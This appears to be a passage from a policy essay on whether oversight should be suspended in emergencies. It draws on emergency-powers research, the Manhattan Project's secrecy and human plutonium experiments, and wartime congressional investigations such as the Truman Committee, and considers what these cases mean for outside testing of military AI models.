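Special advocates are seriously limited because, once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the person whose interests they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it. Dyzenhaus calls a place where no law applies a "black hole" and a place with only the appearance of legal control a "grey hole". He considers the grey hole worse because it makes unchecked power look lawful. An AI evaluator with clearance but no access to the model would be in a grey hole.

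### Who judges the danger better

Posner and Vermeule argue that executives, though fallible, are better placed than judges to decide how to respond to an emergency. Intelligence agencies report to the president, who can act within hours, while judges hear from two sets of lawyers months later. If judges cannot recognize the executive's mistakes, their intervention will block good measures about as readily as bad ones.

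Ackerman doubts that the security services are well informed in the first days after a successful surprise attack, when it matters most. The attack shows that they did not know enough to stop it, so they are likely to strike out blindly. They also have a reason to shift the blame for that failure and to hide their new mistakes.

The internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War is the hardest case for deference. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's claim of necessity in an opinion by Hugo Black, a justice known for defending civil liberties. Government lawyers had withheld from the Court a naval intelligence assessment that undercut the claim, as the Justice Department acknowledged in 2011. The Court repudiated the decision in 2018. The case partly supports Posner and Vermeule, because the judges did no better than the generals, but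 the judges had relied for their facts on the executive that withheld the assessment.

For AI, the premise combines two judgments from the calculation above, the harm from delay and the chance that a model will fail. The president's advisers probably know more than any outside evaluator about what an enemy is planning and what a day's delay would do. But the people who test a model are better placed to judge whether it will fail, because that knowledge comes from testing. A court or legislature could defer to the executive about the threat and still ask for the test results.

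### What extra powers have achieved

If the premises about delay and judgment were right, governments with more freedom of action should handle emergencies better. Researchers have many cases to examine. *State of Emergency*, a book on constitutional emergency powers, reports that governments in at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. This research concerns broad powers, such as ruling by decree, suspending rights and censoring the press. It doesn't directly measure the suspension of auditors or technical testers, so it bears on AI oversight only by analogy.

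The pandemic made it unusually easy to compare countries, because nearly all of them faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over it. In *This time is different*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) scored each country's constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it would gain. Governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare one, in both democracies and autocracies, but how easily they could do so made no clear difference.

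The two economists conclude that governments acted to maximize their power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their estimates do not support the second claim, since governments were also more likely to declare emergencies where officials had recorded more infections. A fairer reading is that governments responded to both the disease and the prospect of power.

They then looked at 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". After accounting for other differences, they found that governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such actions than governments that had not. In autocracies, the constitution's emergency provisions did seem to matter. Where they gave the government few extra powers, 16 percent of autocracies arrested journalists, compared with 52 percent where they gave it many.

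Some governments gained similar powers without declaring an emergency. Among democracies, 79 percent of those whose leaders had weak powers to rule by decree declared an emergency, compared with 41 to 60 percent of those whose leaders had strong decree powers. India imposed a nationwide lockdown by executive decree without declaring a state of emergency or involving parliament. Studies that count only formal declarations will therefore miss some of the most important suspensions of oversight.

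*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between governments' violations of the usual rules and reported COVID-19 deaths. The study tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020 and recorded seven kinds of violation, including abusive policing, restrictions on the media, and emergency laws that sidelined the legislature. It did not count ordinary lockdowns as violations.

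Reported deaths are a poor measure where a government controls the press, so researchers have also used excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries. Neither result proves that oversight saved lives, because democracies differ from autocracies in many ways that affect health. Edgell and colleagues also cite other studies in which more democratic countries were slower to lock down. Oversight may well have caused delay, but the death figures do not show the resulting harm.

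In an earlier analysis of up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after they controlled for the number of people affected. The powers themselves may not have caused the deaths. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which suggests that generous emergency clauses may be a sign of some other weakness in a country's institutions. Still, the result does not support the idea that broader powers save lives.

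### Whether suspensions end

The Roman dictatorship is the classic example of a temporary suspension. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom stayed beyond the six-month limit. The consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, and the Senate kept control of the money, so one powerful overseer remained in place. But Sulla and then Julius Caesar later took the title without the time limit.

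In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argues that modern governments cannot keep emergency rules apart from ordinary law. Citizens get used to the new powers, courts treat emergency rulings as precedents, and agencies created for the crisis stay open. In a recent example from France, a state of emergency declared for 12 days after the 2015 terrorist attacks lasted two years (McCarthy Johnson, *Permanent Emergency*). Just before it expired, Parliament made several of the emergency powers permanent, including those to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship.

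Gross argues that since officials will do whatever they think necessary in a disaster, it is safer for them to break the law openly than for lawmakers to stretch it. The public can then punish them or approve what they did. Under this approach, a defense secretary who skipped a legally required AI test would have to admit it and ask Congress for forgiveness, and the requirement would remain in force for the next model.

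The weak point is that officials must admit what they did. An official who runs a classified program can keep quiet, and then nobody can judge what happened. Ackerman adds that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue during a panic might stir up more panic so they can continue.

#### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) provides the most striking statistic against the premise that emergency suspensions are temporary. In its data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis.

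Both figures are relative. If a democracy's ordinary risk of serious decline were 2 percent a year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without a collapse. But Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports that when a significant decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent of democracies eventually collapsed.

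The main difficulty is selection, because countries already in trouble declare more emergencies. A coup attempt or an insurgency can prompt a declaration and also damage democracy by itself. In an invented example, 100 troubled democracies each have a 10 percent risk of decline, 100 calm ones each have a 2 percent risk, and emergencies have no effect on either group. If 50 of the troubled countries and 10 of the calm ones declare an emergency, about 8.7 percent of the declaring countries will decline, compared with 4.9 percent of the others. Selection alone would make the declaring countries look 78 percent more likely to decline.

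Lührmann and Rooney reduced this problem by controlling for economic development, inequality and other factors, but a president's plan to stay in power is hard to measure. In 2019 they acknowledged the ambiguity, comparing emergencies to a fever that may be both a symptom of a sick democracy and a cause of further harm. Case studies have a similar problem. Brandon Johnson chose to study Weimar Germany, de Gaulle's France and Indira Gandhi's India because emergency powers had helped a dictatorial regime into power there, at least for a time, so his cases can show how emergencies go wrong but not how often they do.

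Maerz's *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* reported worrying developments during the pandemic in 89 countries, most of which were already autocratic. But many restrictions receded. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), the broadest study of recovery, examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries quickly returned to their earlier standards of civil liberties and institutional quality. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency. So suspensions are often temporary, as the argument assumes, but that assumption is least reliable when the most oversight is suspended.

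#### The ratchet thesis

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterward, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. The next crisis starts from that higher level, so government ratchets upward. In his account, new agencies defend their budgets, the people who benefit lobby to keep them, and the public comes to see government's new role as normal.

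Posner and Vermeule reply that the thesis does not explain why political forces strong enough to expand government in a crisis would be too weak to shrink it later. If voters keep a power after the danger has passed, they may have learned that it is useful. It is also hard to know how large a government would have become without the crisis. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors.

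American national emergencies show that a temporary legal form can become permanent, which partly supports Higgs. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* notes that President Truman's Korean War emergency of 1950 later helped to justify sending troops to Vietnam and remained in effect until Congress acted in 1976. Emergencies continued to last for decades after that reform. More than forty were in force at the start of 2025, the oldest of them President Carter's 1979 declaration over Iran. But most of these emergencies support economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals, so they are much weaker evidence about whether oversight at home stops working.

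#### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Sunset clauses are meant to keep emergency powers from outlasting the emergency, and the Patriot Act is a good test because Congress passed it within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. The act set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered demands for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and then extended both repeatedly.

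The pattern changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was using the business-records power to collect data on Americans' phone calls in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which then had all five members, studied the program and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The provisions lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored them only after banning bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress had not revived them five years later.

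The expiry dates achieved little for twelve years. They began to matter after a leak revealed what the government was doing and an oversight board examined whether it worked. A sunset clause on the suspension of oversight itself is especially prone to this problem, because the suspension cuts off information Congress would need to decide whether to renew it. If Congress suspended AI testing for a year, it would reach the deadline without that year's test results, and officials could truthfully report that testers had found no serious faults in that time, because no tests had been done.

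#### After 1945

The end of the Second World War is the best evidence against the claim that emergency expansions of government generally persist. During the war, the United States rationed food and fuel, fixed prices, directed factories and censored overseas mail. The Office of Censorship and the War Production Board both closed before the end of 1945, and most price controls ended during 1946. Federal spending fell from about 41 percent of national output in fiscal 1945 to about 11 percent in 1948, close to its 1940 level.

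Higgs could point to wartime measures that remained, such as deducting income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943. But controls generally disappeared fastest when they annoyed millions of people every day. Shoppers wanted meat, manufacturers wanted to set their own prices, and both could complain to Congress. Secrecy over atomic research inconvenienced far fewer voters, and Congress made it permanent law in August 1946.

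## Secrecy and the Manhattan Project

The atomic secrecy that Congress made permanent in 1946 began as an agreement among physicists not to publish. The US Army turned it into a system that hid the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs, from nearly every member of Congress. Congress kept its committees, its auditors and all its legal powers, but it could not see what it was paying for.

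### How secrecy cuts off an overseer

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would harm national security, and people who pass that information to anyone unauthorized face penalties. Compartmentalization limits each person, even one with a clearance, to the information required for their task. Voluntary self-censorship is an agreement among scientists, editors or companies to withhold information they could legally publish.

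Suppose a legislature's auditor is examining a military AI program when the defense ministry classifies it. She now needs a clearance, possibly from the ministry itself. She has to read the files in a secure room and leave her notes there. Her report is as secret as its sources, so only a few cleared legislators can read it, and they can't explain in public why they want to cut the program's budget. Classification has slowed her audit and removed most of its audience, even though nobody has refused her anything.

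Compartmentalization can stop an inspector even after she gets a clearance. She must also show a "need to know", and the program's managers usually decide who has one. Each engineer she interviews can explain only one component, so she may never meet anyone who knows about a fault in how two components work together. Compartments can also cover much of an agency's work. *Intelligence Monograph*, a 1977 CIA critique of its own compartments, estimated that codeword-protected material might figure in up to half of the agency's working hours.

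Self-censorship is the hardest of these to challenge because it leaves no order for a court to review and no document for a legislature to demand. An overseer who relies on published work may not know that anything was withheld.

### The physicists stop publishing

In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States, including the Hungarian Leo Szilard, proposed withholding papers on uranium fission because they feared a German bomb. Their American colleagues at first declined, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, part of an official history. They changed their minds after war broke out in Europe, and in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to withhold sensitive papers.

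Withholding fission research from publication probably hindered Germany's nuclear program. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that slowed them. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that well-known Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

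The silence also left legislators uninformed. Senator Elmer Thomas chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Army's funding. When officials briefed him on the bomb in 1944, he had never heard the word "fission", according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a Statecraft interview about her research.

### General Groves's compartments

The Army took over the bomb program in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Under his security rules, people received only the information they needed for their jobs and worked in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. Managers split up blueprints, spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers, and gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. Groves applied the policy to "everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel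 and members of Congress".

Many scientists thought the compartments slowed the work. Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if people in separate compartments had been able to combine what they knew. Nobody can test that figure, and Szilard had fought with Groves throughout the war. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after a month, partly because of the policy. In September 1945 the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had needed to be strict, but complained of wasted talent and lost time. Groves thought the compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

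Groves relaxed security when it threatened the schedule. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite an Army investigator's suspicions about Oppenheimer's Communist associations. The same associations came up at the hearing that ended his clearance in 1954. Groves made no similar exception for Congress until he needed it to fund the project.

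### Truman drops his question

In March 1941 the Senate created a committee under Harry Truman to investigate defense contracts, and the committee built a strong record of finding waste. In June 1943 its staff asked about a plant at Pasco, Washington. This was the Hanford site, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June, and the transcript appears in Stoff's document collection *Manhattan Project* (1991). Stimson described the plant as part of a secret development known to "two or three men in the whole world", though hundreds of scientists knew about it by then. Truman agreed to drop the matter before Stimson had explained anything, and ended by saying, "You don't need to tell me anything else."

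Truman's committee had heard that the Army was stripping machinery from an unused plant in Minneapolis to equip the Hanford plant near Pasco, and Truman had asked only why. Stimson could have had someone check that without revealing what Hanford was for.

The promise did not hold completely. In March 1944 Truman asked to send an investigator to Hanford to look into waste, and Stimson refused. Press censors suppressed news of an oversight inquiry as well as news of the weapon. When a Washington Post columnist reported in late 1943 that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state, the Office of Censorship got the story withdrawn before it had spread far, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

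Stimson had some reason to worry about telling senators. A month after the phone call, Truman wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard the site was for a secret weapon that would make "a terrific explosion". Truman had learned enough to be indiscreet, although accounts of the project usually describe him as knowing nothing about it until he became president.

### Seven legislators

At first the Army paid for the bomb out of money that Congress had approved for other military purposes. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, agreed to get the funding passed without debate. Statecraft reports that the sum was $800 million, listed under the heading "expediting production".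 Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no one who asked what the phrase meant.

The seven heard only from people who wanted the money, had no expert of their own to consult, and pledged their support in the same meetings.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, had heard rumors of waste and had been asking to visit the sites since late 1943. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the confrontation the next day in a note to Stimson. By then the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, but Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know its nature (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). He therefore could not have judged whether the spending he was defending was sensible.

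Patterson suggested giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial plant. This was a sensible compromise, because a congressman could check those costs for waste without knowing how the bomb worked. In May, Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with Groves as their guide, and came back satisfied. Engel got the visit because he could contest an appropriation, whereas Truman's committee, which could only investigate, never gained access during the war.

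### Safety work inside the secret

The project took radiation seriously from the start. It set up a health division in Chicago in July 1942, before anyone had run a reactor, and later added others at Los Alamos and the University of Rochester, as Moss and Eckhardt recount in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*. These groups tested workers' blood, studied how radioactive materials affected animals and advised on safe handling. They had good access and trained staff, but they answered to the people building the bomb.

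Health staff could get safety work done. In January 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg warned that even a milligram of plutonium might do great harm if it stayed in the body. He asked for a safety program and for studies of where plutonium went in the body. Joseph Hamilton's laboratory at Berkeley was soon testing plutonium on rats.

The limit for plutonium in a worker's body shows how such decisions were made. Before the war, a committee had set a limit of 0.1 micrograms for radium, which had killed workers who painted watch dials. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995), the product of an inquiry that President Clinton ordered, traces what followed:

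- The project first allowed 5 micrograms of plutonium, by comparing the energy of its radiation with radium's.
- In 1945 it lowered the limit to 1 microgram, after animal tests showed that plutonium settled in a different part of the bone. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, added that this would take care of "the medico-legal aspect".
- In September 1949 American, British and Canadian experts agreed on 0.1 micrograms, because further tests suggested that plutonium could be fifteen times as toxic as radium.
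- Langham objected that this might add millions of dollars to construction costs. In January 1950 he and four other scientists met without keeping minutes, and the government adopted 0.5 micrograms.

The last figure was still in use in 1995, so the scientists may well have chosen a reasonable limit. But the workers who bore the risk had no way to know that cost had been part of the discussion.

#### Accidental chain reactions

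Compartmentalization could also make the work more dangerous. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction and release a lethal burst of radiation, and much less is needed in water, which slows the neutrons. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing this, because the Army had not told them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent him to explain, and on Oppenheimer's instructions he told the plant's managers that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless their staff knew the physics. The Army relented, and engineers redesigned the plant.

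Los Alamos was less careful with its own experiments. Two of its physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents in August 1945 and May 1946 in which they brought plutonium too close to a chain reaction by hand. The laboratory then switched to remote controls.

#### Fallout from the first test

Before the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, physicians and physicists warned that the wind could carry radioactive dust onto nearby ranches and towns. Groves at first worried that preparing for fallout would reveal the test, but he accepted a plan. Monitors followed the cloud by car, and soldiers waited with trucks to evacuate people.

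Project officials evacuated no one after the Trinity test, although monitors measured high radiation in places. The Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded and did not tell residents about the fallout. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, frankly advised Groves, who ran the project, that any similar test needed a site with nobody living within about 150 miles. The ranchers could not read this advice. New Mexico's downwind residents became eligible for federal compensation only in 2025.

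### The plutonium injections

By March 1945, urine tests suggested that some Los Alamos workers had absorbed plutonium near or above the allowed limit. But the estimates relied on animal data. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, recommended injecting a hospital patient with a known amount of plutonium and measuring how much the patient excreted, and Oppenheimer endorsed the idea.

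Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium: eleven at Rochester, three in Chicago, three in California and one at Oak Ridge. The doctors expected the injections to cause no immediate illness, and apparently they caused none. They knew that cancer might follow after ten or twenty years, but thought they could avoid that risk by choosing patients who would die sooner. The results gave the project a method for monitoring workers that laboratories still used, with small changes, fifty years later.

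The experiment could not help the patients. When government investigators examined the sixteen surviving medical charts in 1974, they found a record of consent in only one. Some testimony indicates that doctors gave the Chicago patients some information. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that the patients at Rochester and in California never learned they were part of such an experiment.

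Wartime secrecy meant that nobody outside the Manhattan Project could object to its experiments on patients, and the health staff who might have protected the patients wanted the data. Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of consent, however, because doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking.

#### Hiding the records

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project in January 1947. A senior medical officer had just recommended releasing the report on two of the Chicago patients because it contained nothing that the secrecy rules protected. In February a declassification officer at the commission refused, warning of a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. The commission restricted the report again that spring.

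A commission memo from the same year, which the Deseret News quoted in *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), made this a general policy. Staff were to classify documents on human experiments as secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

In 1947 the commission also adopted a rule that future experiments needed the patient's informed consent. The standard was early and admirable, but officials then used it to decide which old experiments to hide. The Advisory Committee found in *The AEC's Reaction* that the records of seventeen of the eighteen injections stayed secret because those injections predated the rule and did not meet it. Moss and Eckhardt note that some results appeared in scientific journals in the early 1950s, without the patients' names. The full report did not become public until 1971. Two years later, researchers examined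 three surviving patients and still did not tell them the real reason.

The Advisory Committee accepted that the government had good reasons for many of its secrets, but objected that officials had publicly promised to limit secrecy to national security while privately using it to avoid embarrassment. According to the AIP science policy bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee also judged that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. An outside reviewer with clearance could have caught the misuse of secrecy in 1947, because the declassification officer had written down the real reason for it.

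### The scientists who objected to the bomb's use

The refugee physicists had wanted a bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December for this reason, and security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why. Nobody in the project had the job of asking whether it should continue now that its original purpose was gone.

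In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first, and warned that using it without notice would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington, failed to see Stimson and left it with an aide. Four scientific advisers, all senior figures in the project, then considered a demonstration and replied that they could propose none likely to end the war. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. His advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum.

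Szilard tried to reach the president directly. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July, opposed any use of the bomb in the current phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures, and he never submitted it. To win more support, he wrote a milder version, which accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) lists seventy signatories including him, though some accounts count seventy besides him.

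Szilard gave the petition, dated 17 July, to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory. Compton passed it to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, and then an assistant in Stimson's office filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report on Papers Past, says that Nichols had urged Groves to forward the scientists' papers to the president.

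On 4 July 1945, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). After the war, somebody drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the lists were used to punish the signatories, which is plausible but unproven.

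Not all the scientists agreed with the petition. In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels poll about 150 of them in Chicago. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. But the most popular answer, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use, which could have meant anything from an explosion over the sea to an attack on a naval base.

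A few objections did reach senior officials. Oswald Brewster, an engineer on the project, wrote a letter that apparently got to Truman. Ralph Bard argued in late June for warning Japan, which he could do because he was already the Navy's representative on the Interim Committee.

### Safety and purpose

Secrecy restricted efforts to protect employees far less than it restricted questions about the project's purpose. Seaborg raised both kinds of concern. His 1944 warning about plutonium led to a research program within months. He also signed the Franck Report, which received a short reply from four colleagues. The plutonium warning helped the project because sick workers would have slowed it down, while the Franck Report could only have delayed or stopped what the managers were trying to do.

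The people who questioned the bomb's purpose were not always better than others at protecting outsiders. J. J. Nickson, a Chicago physician, signed both the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, but he also co-authored the report on the plutonium injections in Chicago.

The defense of Groves's secrecy is strong where it concerns the enemy. His officers found no sign of German or Japanese espionage, and an open debate would have revealed the bomb project to both countries and to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union found out anyway. Aftergood (2014) notes that the official history written in 1944 wrongly assumed that prompt action had stopped any substantial leak. At the time, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was preparing to hand over much of the bomb's design. Like Ames and Hanssen, Fuchs was an insider, so keeping Engel out of Oak Ridge did nothing to stop him.

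None of this justifies holding back the petition. Truman, Stimson and everyone who handled it on its way to them already knew about the bomb, so Groves could have sent it the day he received it without revealing the secret to anyone new. Truman and Stimson might well have rejected it, since it offered little that the Interim Committee had not heard, but they would at least have known that seventy of the project's staff disagreed.

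### How far the comparison carries to AI

A government could not hide the existence of frontier AI as Groves hid the bomb. Private companies developed it and sell it to the public, and their researchers are well known. METR and other evaluators have already tested many models. If a company's product harms people, some of them will notice and complain, which the patients injected with plutonium could not do because they did not know what the doctors had given them.

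Secrecy about particular models is much easier. A ministry could classify a military version along with its test results and instructions. AI companies already limit who can see a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could copy them. They also censor what they publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. The US government has not published its framework for frontier models.

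If AI work were placed under similar secrecy, the safety staff would probably keep their jobs and do useful work. A general wants to know whether a model will fail in the field, just as Groves wanted to know whether plutonium would poison his workers. But an employee who asked whether the model should choose targets at all would be in Szilard's position, and would need a way to reach someone with authority without going through the program's managers.

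Unlike Truman's committee, outside evaluators would know what to ask. METR could ask how the secret version differs from the public one it had tested, and which safeguards the developer had removed. But without clearances its staff could not get an answer, and the public model's results might be a poor guide to the one in use.

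## Audits and legislative investigations in wartime

In an audit, someone outside a program examines its records and spending, either while it is running or afterward. A legislative investigation is an inquiry by a committee of lawmakers, usually with power to summon witnesses and documents. Harry Truman's Senate committee spent World War II investigating almost everything the military bought, though it backed away from the Hanford plutonium plant.

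Checks on spending may outlast checks on policy because the government benefits from them. A general gets better aircraft when senators catch a supplier shipping bad engines, but gains nothing when they dispute his strategy. Legislatures also vote money every year, so officials who need the next appropriation have a reason to answer questions about the last one. Auditors can start after the money is spent, which weakens the complaint that oversight causes delay, although such audits come too late to stop the first mistake.

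### The Truman Committee

In 1940, after Germany overran France, Congress hurriedly approved more than $10.5 billion for defense. In February 1941, Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, warned his colleagues against favoring big companies and awarding contracts based on friendship or party ties. On 1 March the Senate unanimously created a seven-member committee, chaired by Truman, with a budget of $15,000. Congressional leaders reassured President Roosevelt that Truman would be more sympathetic than other investigators and could not cause much trouble on that budget, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Truman Committee*.

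Truman spent more than half of the money on a chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, a former federal prosecutor. According to the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight, the committee's budget rose because of its early results, to $50,000 by the autumn and to $360,000 over three years.

The committee could subpoena witnesses and papers, but it got much of its information from visits and letters. Truman asked radio listeners to report irregularities, and thousands wrote in. The committee first investigated barracks, which senators could inspect without technical training. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* describes visits to nine army camps, where cost overruns were normal. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, the contract required 17 miles of railroad to carry building supplies, but the line was not ready in time, so trucks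 brought everything. The Army then changed how it awarded contracts.

Truman showed draft reports to the people criticized in them so they could correct errors, and he sought unanimous reports from senators of both parties. By the time it closed in 1948, the committee had held 432 public hearings and 300 closed sessions and issued 51 reports.

#### Bad engines and falsified records

Some of the committee's most valuable work concerned safety. It found that the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation had sold faulty steel for ships and falsified quality reports, and that defective Curtiss-Wright engines had led to the deaths of student pilots. An Army inspector who complained about rough bearings at Wright Aeronautical, a Curtiss-Wright company, was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". Employees said managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork identifying bad parts so that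 they could be passed off as good.

A financial audit alone would probably have missed this, because the government had received the engines it was invoiced for. The investigators needed the inspection records and people who could tell them the records were false. Some Army officers called it insubordination for such people to write to elected officials.

#### Pearl Harbor and the rule about strategy

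When the United States entered the war in December 1941, critics in the White House and Congress called for dissolving the committee. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war who later argued with Congressman Engel about the atomic plants, complained that answering its questions would take time from the war. The committee replied that it had spent eight months identifying what slowed production, which was a good answer to Patterson because he also wanted faster production.

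Truman, who called the committee a "benevolent policeman", also protected it by keeping it out of military strategy and tactics. He did not tell commanders where to fight or whom to promote. The boundary was not exact, though. One report accused generals of running the war effort "along Civil war lines", and in August 1941 Truman conceded that the White House was responsible for poor organization of the defense program.

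Truman's caution had drawbacks. Critics accused the committee of avoiding controversial matters such as racial discrimination by military contractors. In 1942 it cleared Senator Albert Chandler, a fellow Democrat, of helping a contractor who had given him a swimming pool built partly from scarce steel and brass. The committee's restraint also depended on its chairman. The Senate turned it into a permanent subcommittee in 1948, and Joseph McCarthy became chairman in 1953.

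#### How much money it saved

A common estimate is that the committee saved $10 billion to $15 billion, or roughly 3 to 5 percent of what the United States spent on the war. The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits it with saving "billions", but the figure on another Senate history page is "millions". General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army construction, reportedly estimated that it saved $250 million on camps alone.

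These figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the government would have spent without the committee. An investigator can count a canceled order or a refund, but not the overcharges that contractors never attempted because they feared a hearing. The committee may also get credit for reforms that the Army would have made anyway. The larger totals are little better than guesses, but even the Somervell figure would be nearly 700 times the committee's budget, so the committee was almost certainly worth its cost.

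### The Civil War committee that judged generals

Truman had studied the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War, which Congress created in December 1861 after Union defeats at Bull Run and Ball's Bluff. Its three senators and four representatives could send for "persons and papers" on any aspect of the war. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Congress Investigates the Civil War*, they intended to influence the president's military decisions. Critics complained that the members had no military experience.

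According to the Levin Center's *Joint Committee on the Conduct of the Civil War* (2022), the committee met in secret, forbade witnesses to talk to the press, and required no quorum, so its members rarely all attended together. But members leaked testimony when it suited them. In March 1862, they gave a newspaper the statement of General John C. Frémont, whom they favored, to help him regain a command.

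The Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War pressed Lincoln to dismiss General George McClellan, whom he eventually removed on his own terms. The committee had more effect on General Charles Stone, whom it blamed for Union defeats and suspected of disloyalty. Lincoln gave in to its demands and approved Stone's arrest, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War*. The Army held Stone for 189 days without charging him. Confederate commander Robert E. Lee joked that the committee's harassment of Union generals was worth at least two divisions to him.

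The committee also did work similar to that of Truman's committee. It examined corrupt supply contracts and gunboat construction, visited wounded soldiers, and investigated a massacre of Cheyenne Indians by American troops. It met 272 times in four years, and its published testimony preserved facts about the war that might otherwise have been lost.

The Civil War committee questioned policy until the fighting ended, partly because Lincoln and his cabinet cooperated with it and his party controlled Congress. Checks on spending are therefore not the only kind that can survive a war. The two committees suggest instead that legislators need less expertise to investigate purchases than to investigate policy, and risk doing less harm. They can compare a barracks with its contract, but few have the military knowledge to judge a general's retreat.

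### GAO's unexamined vouchers

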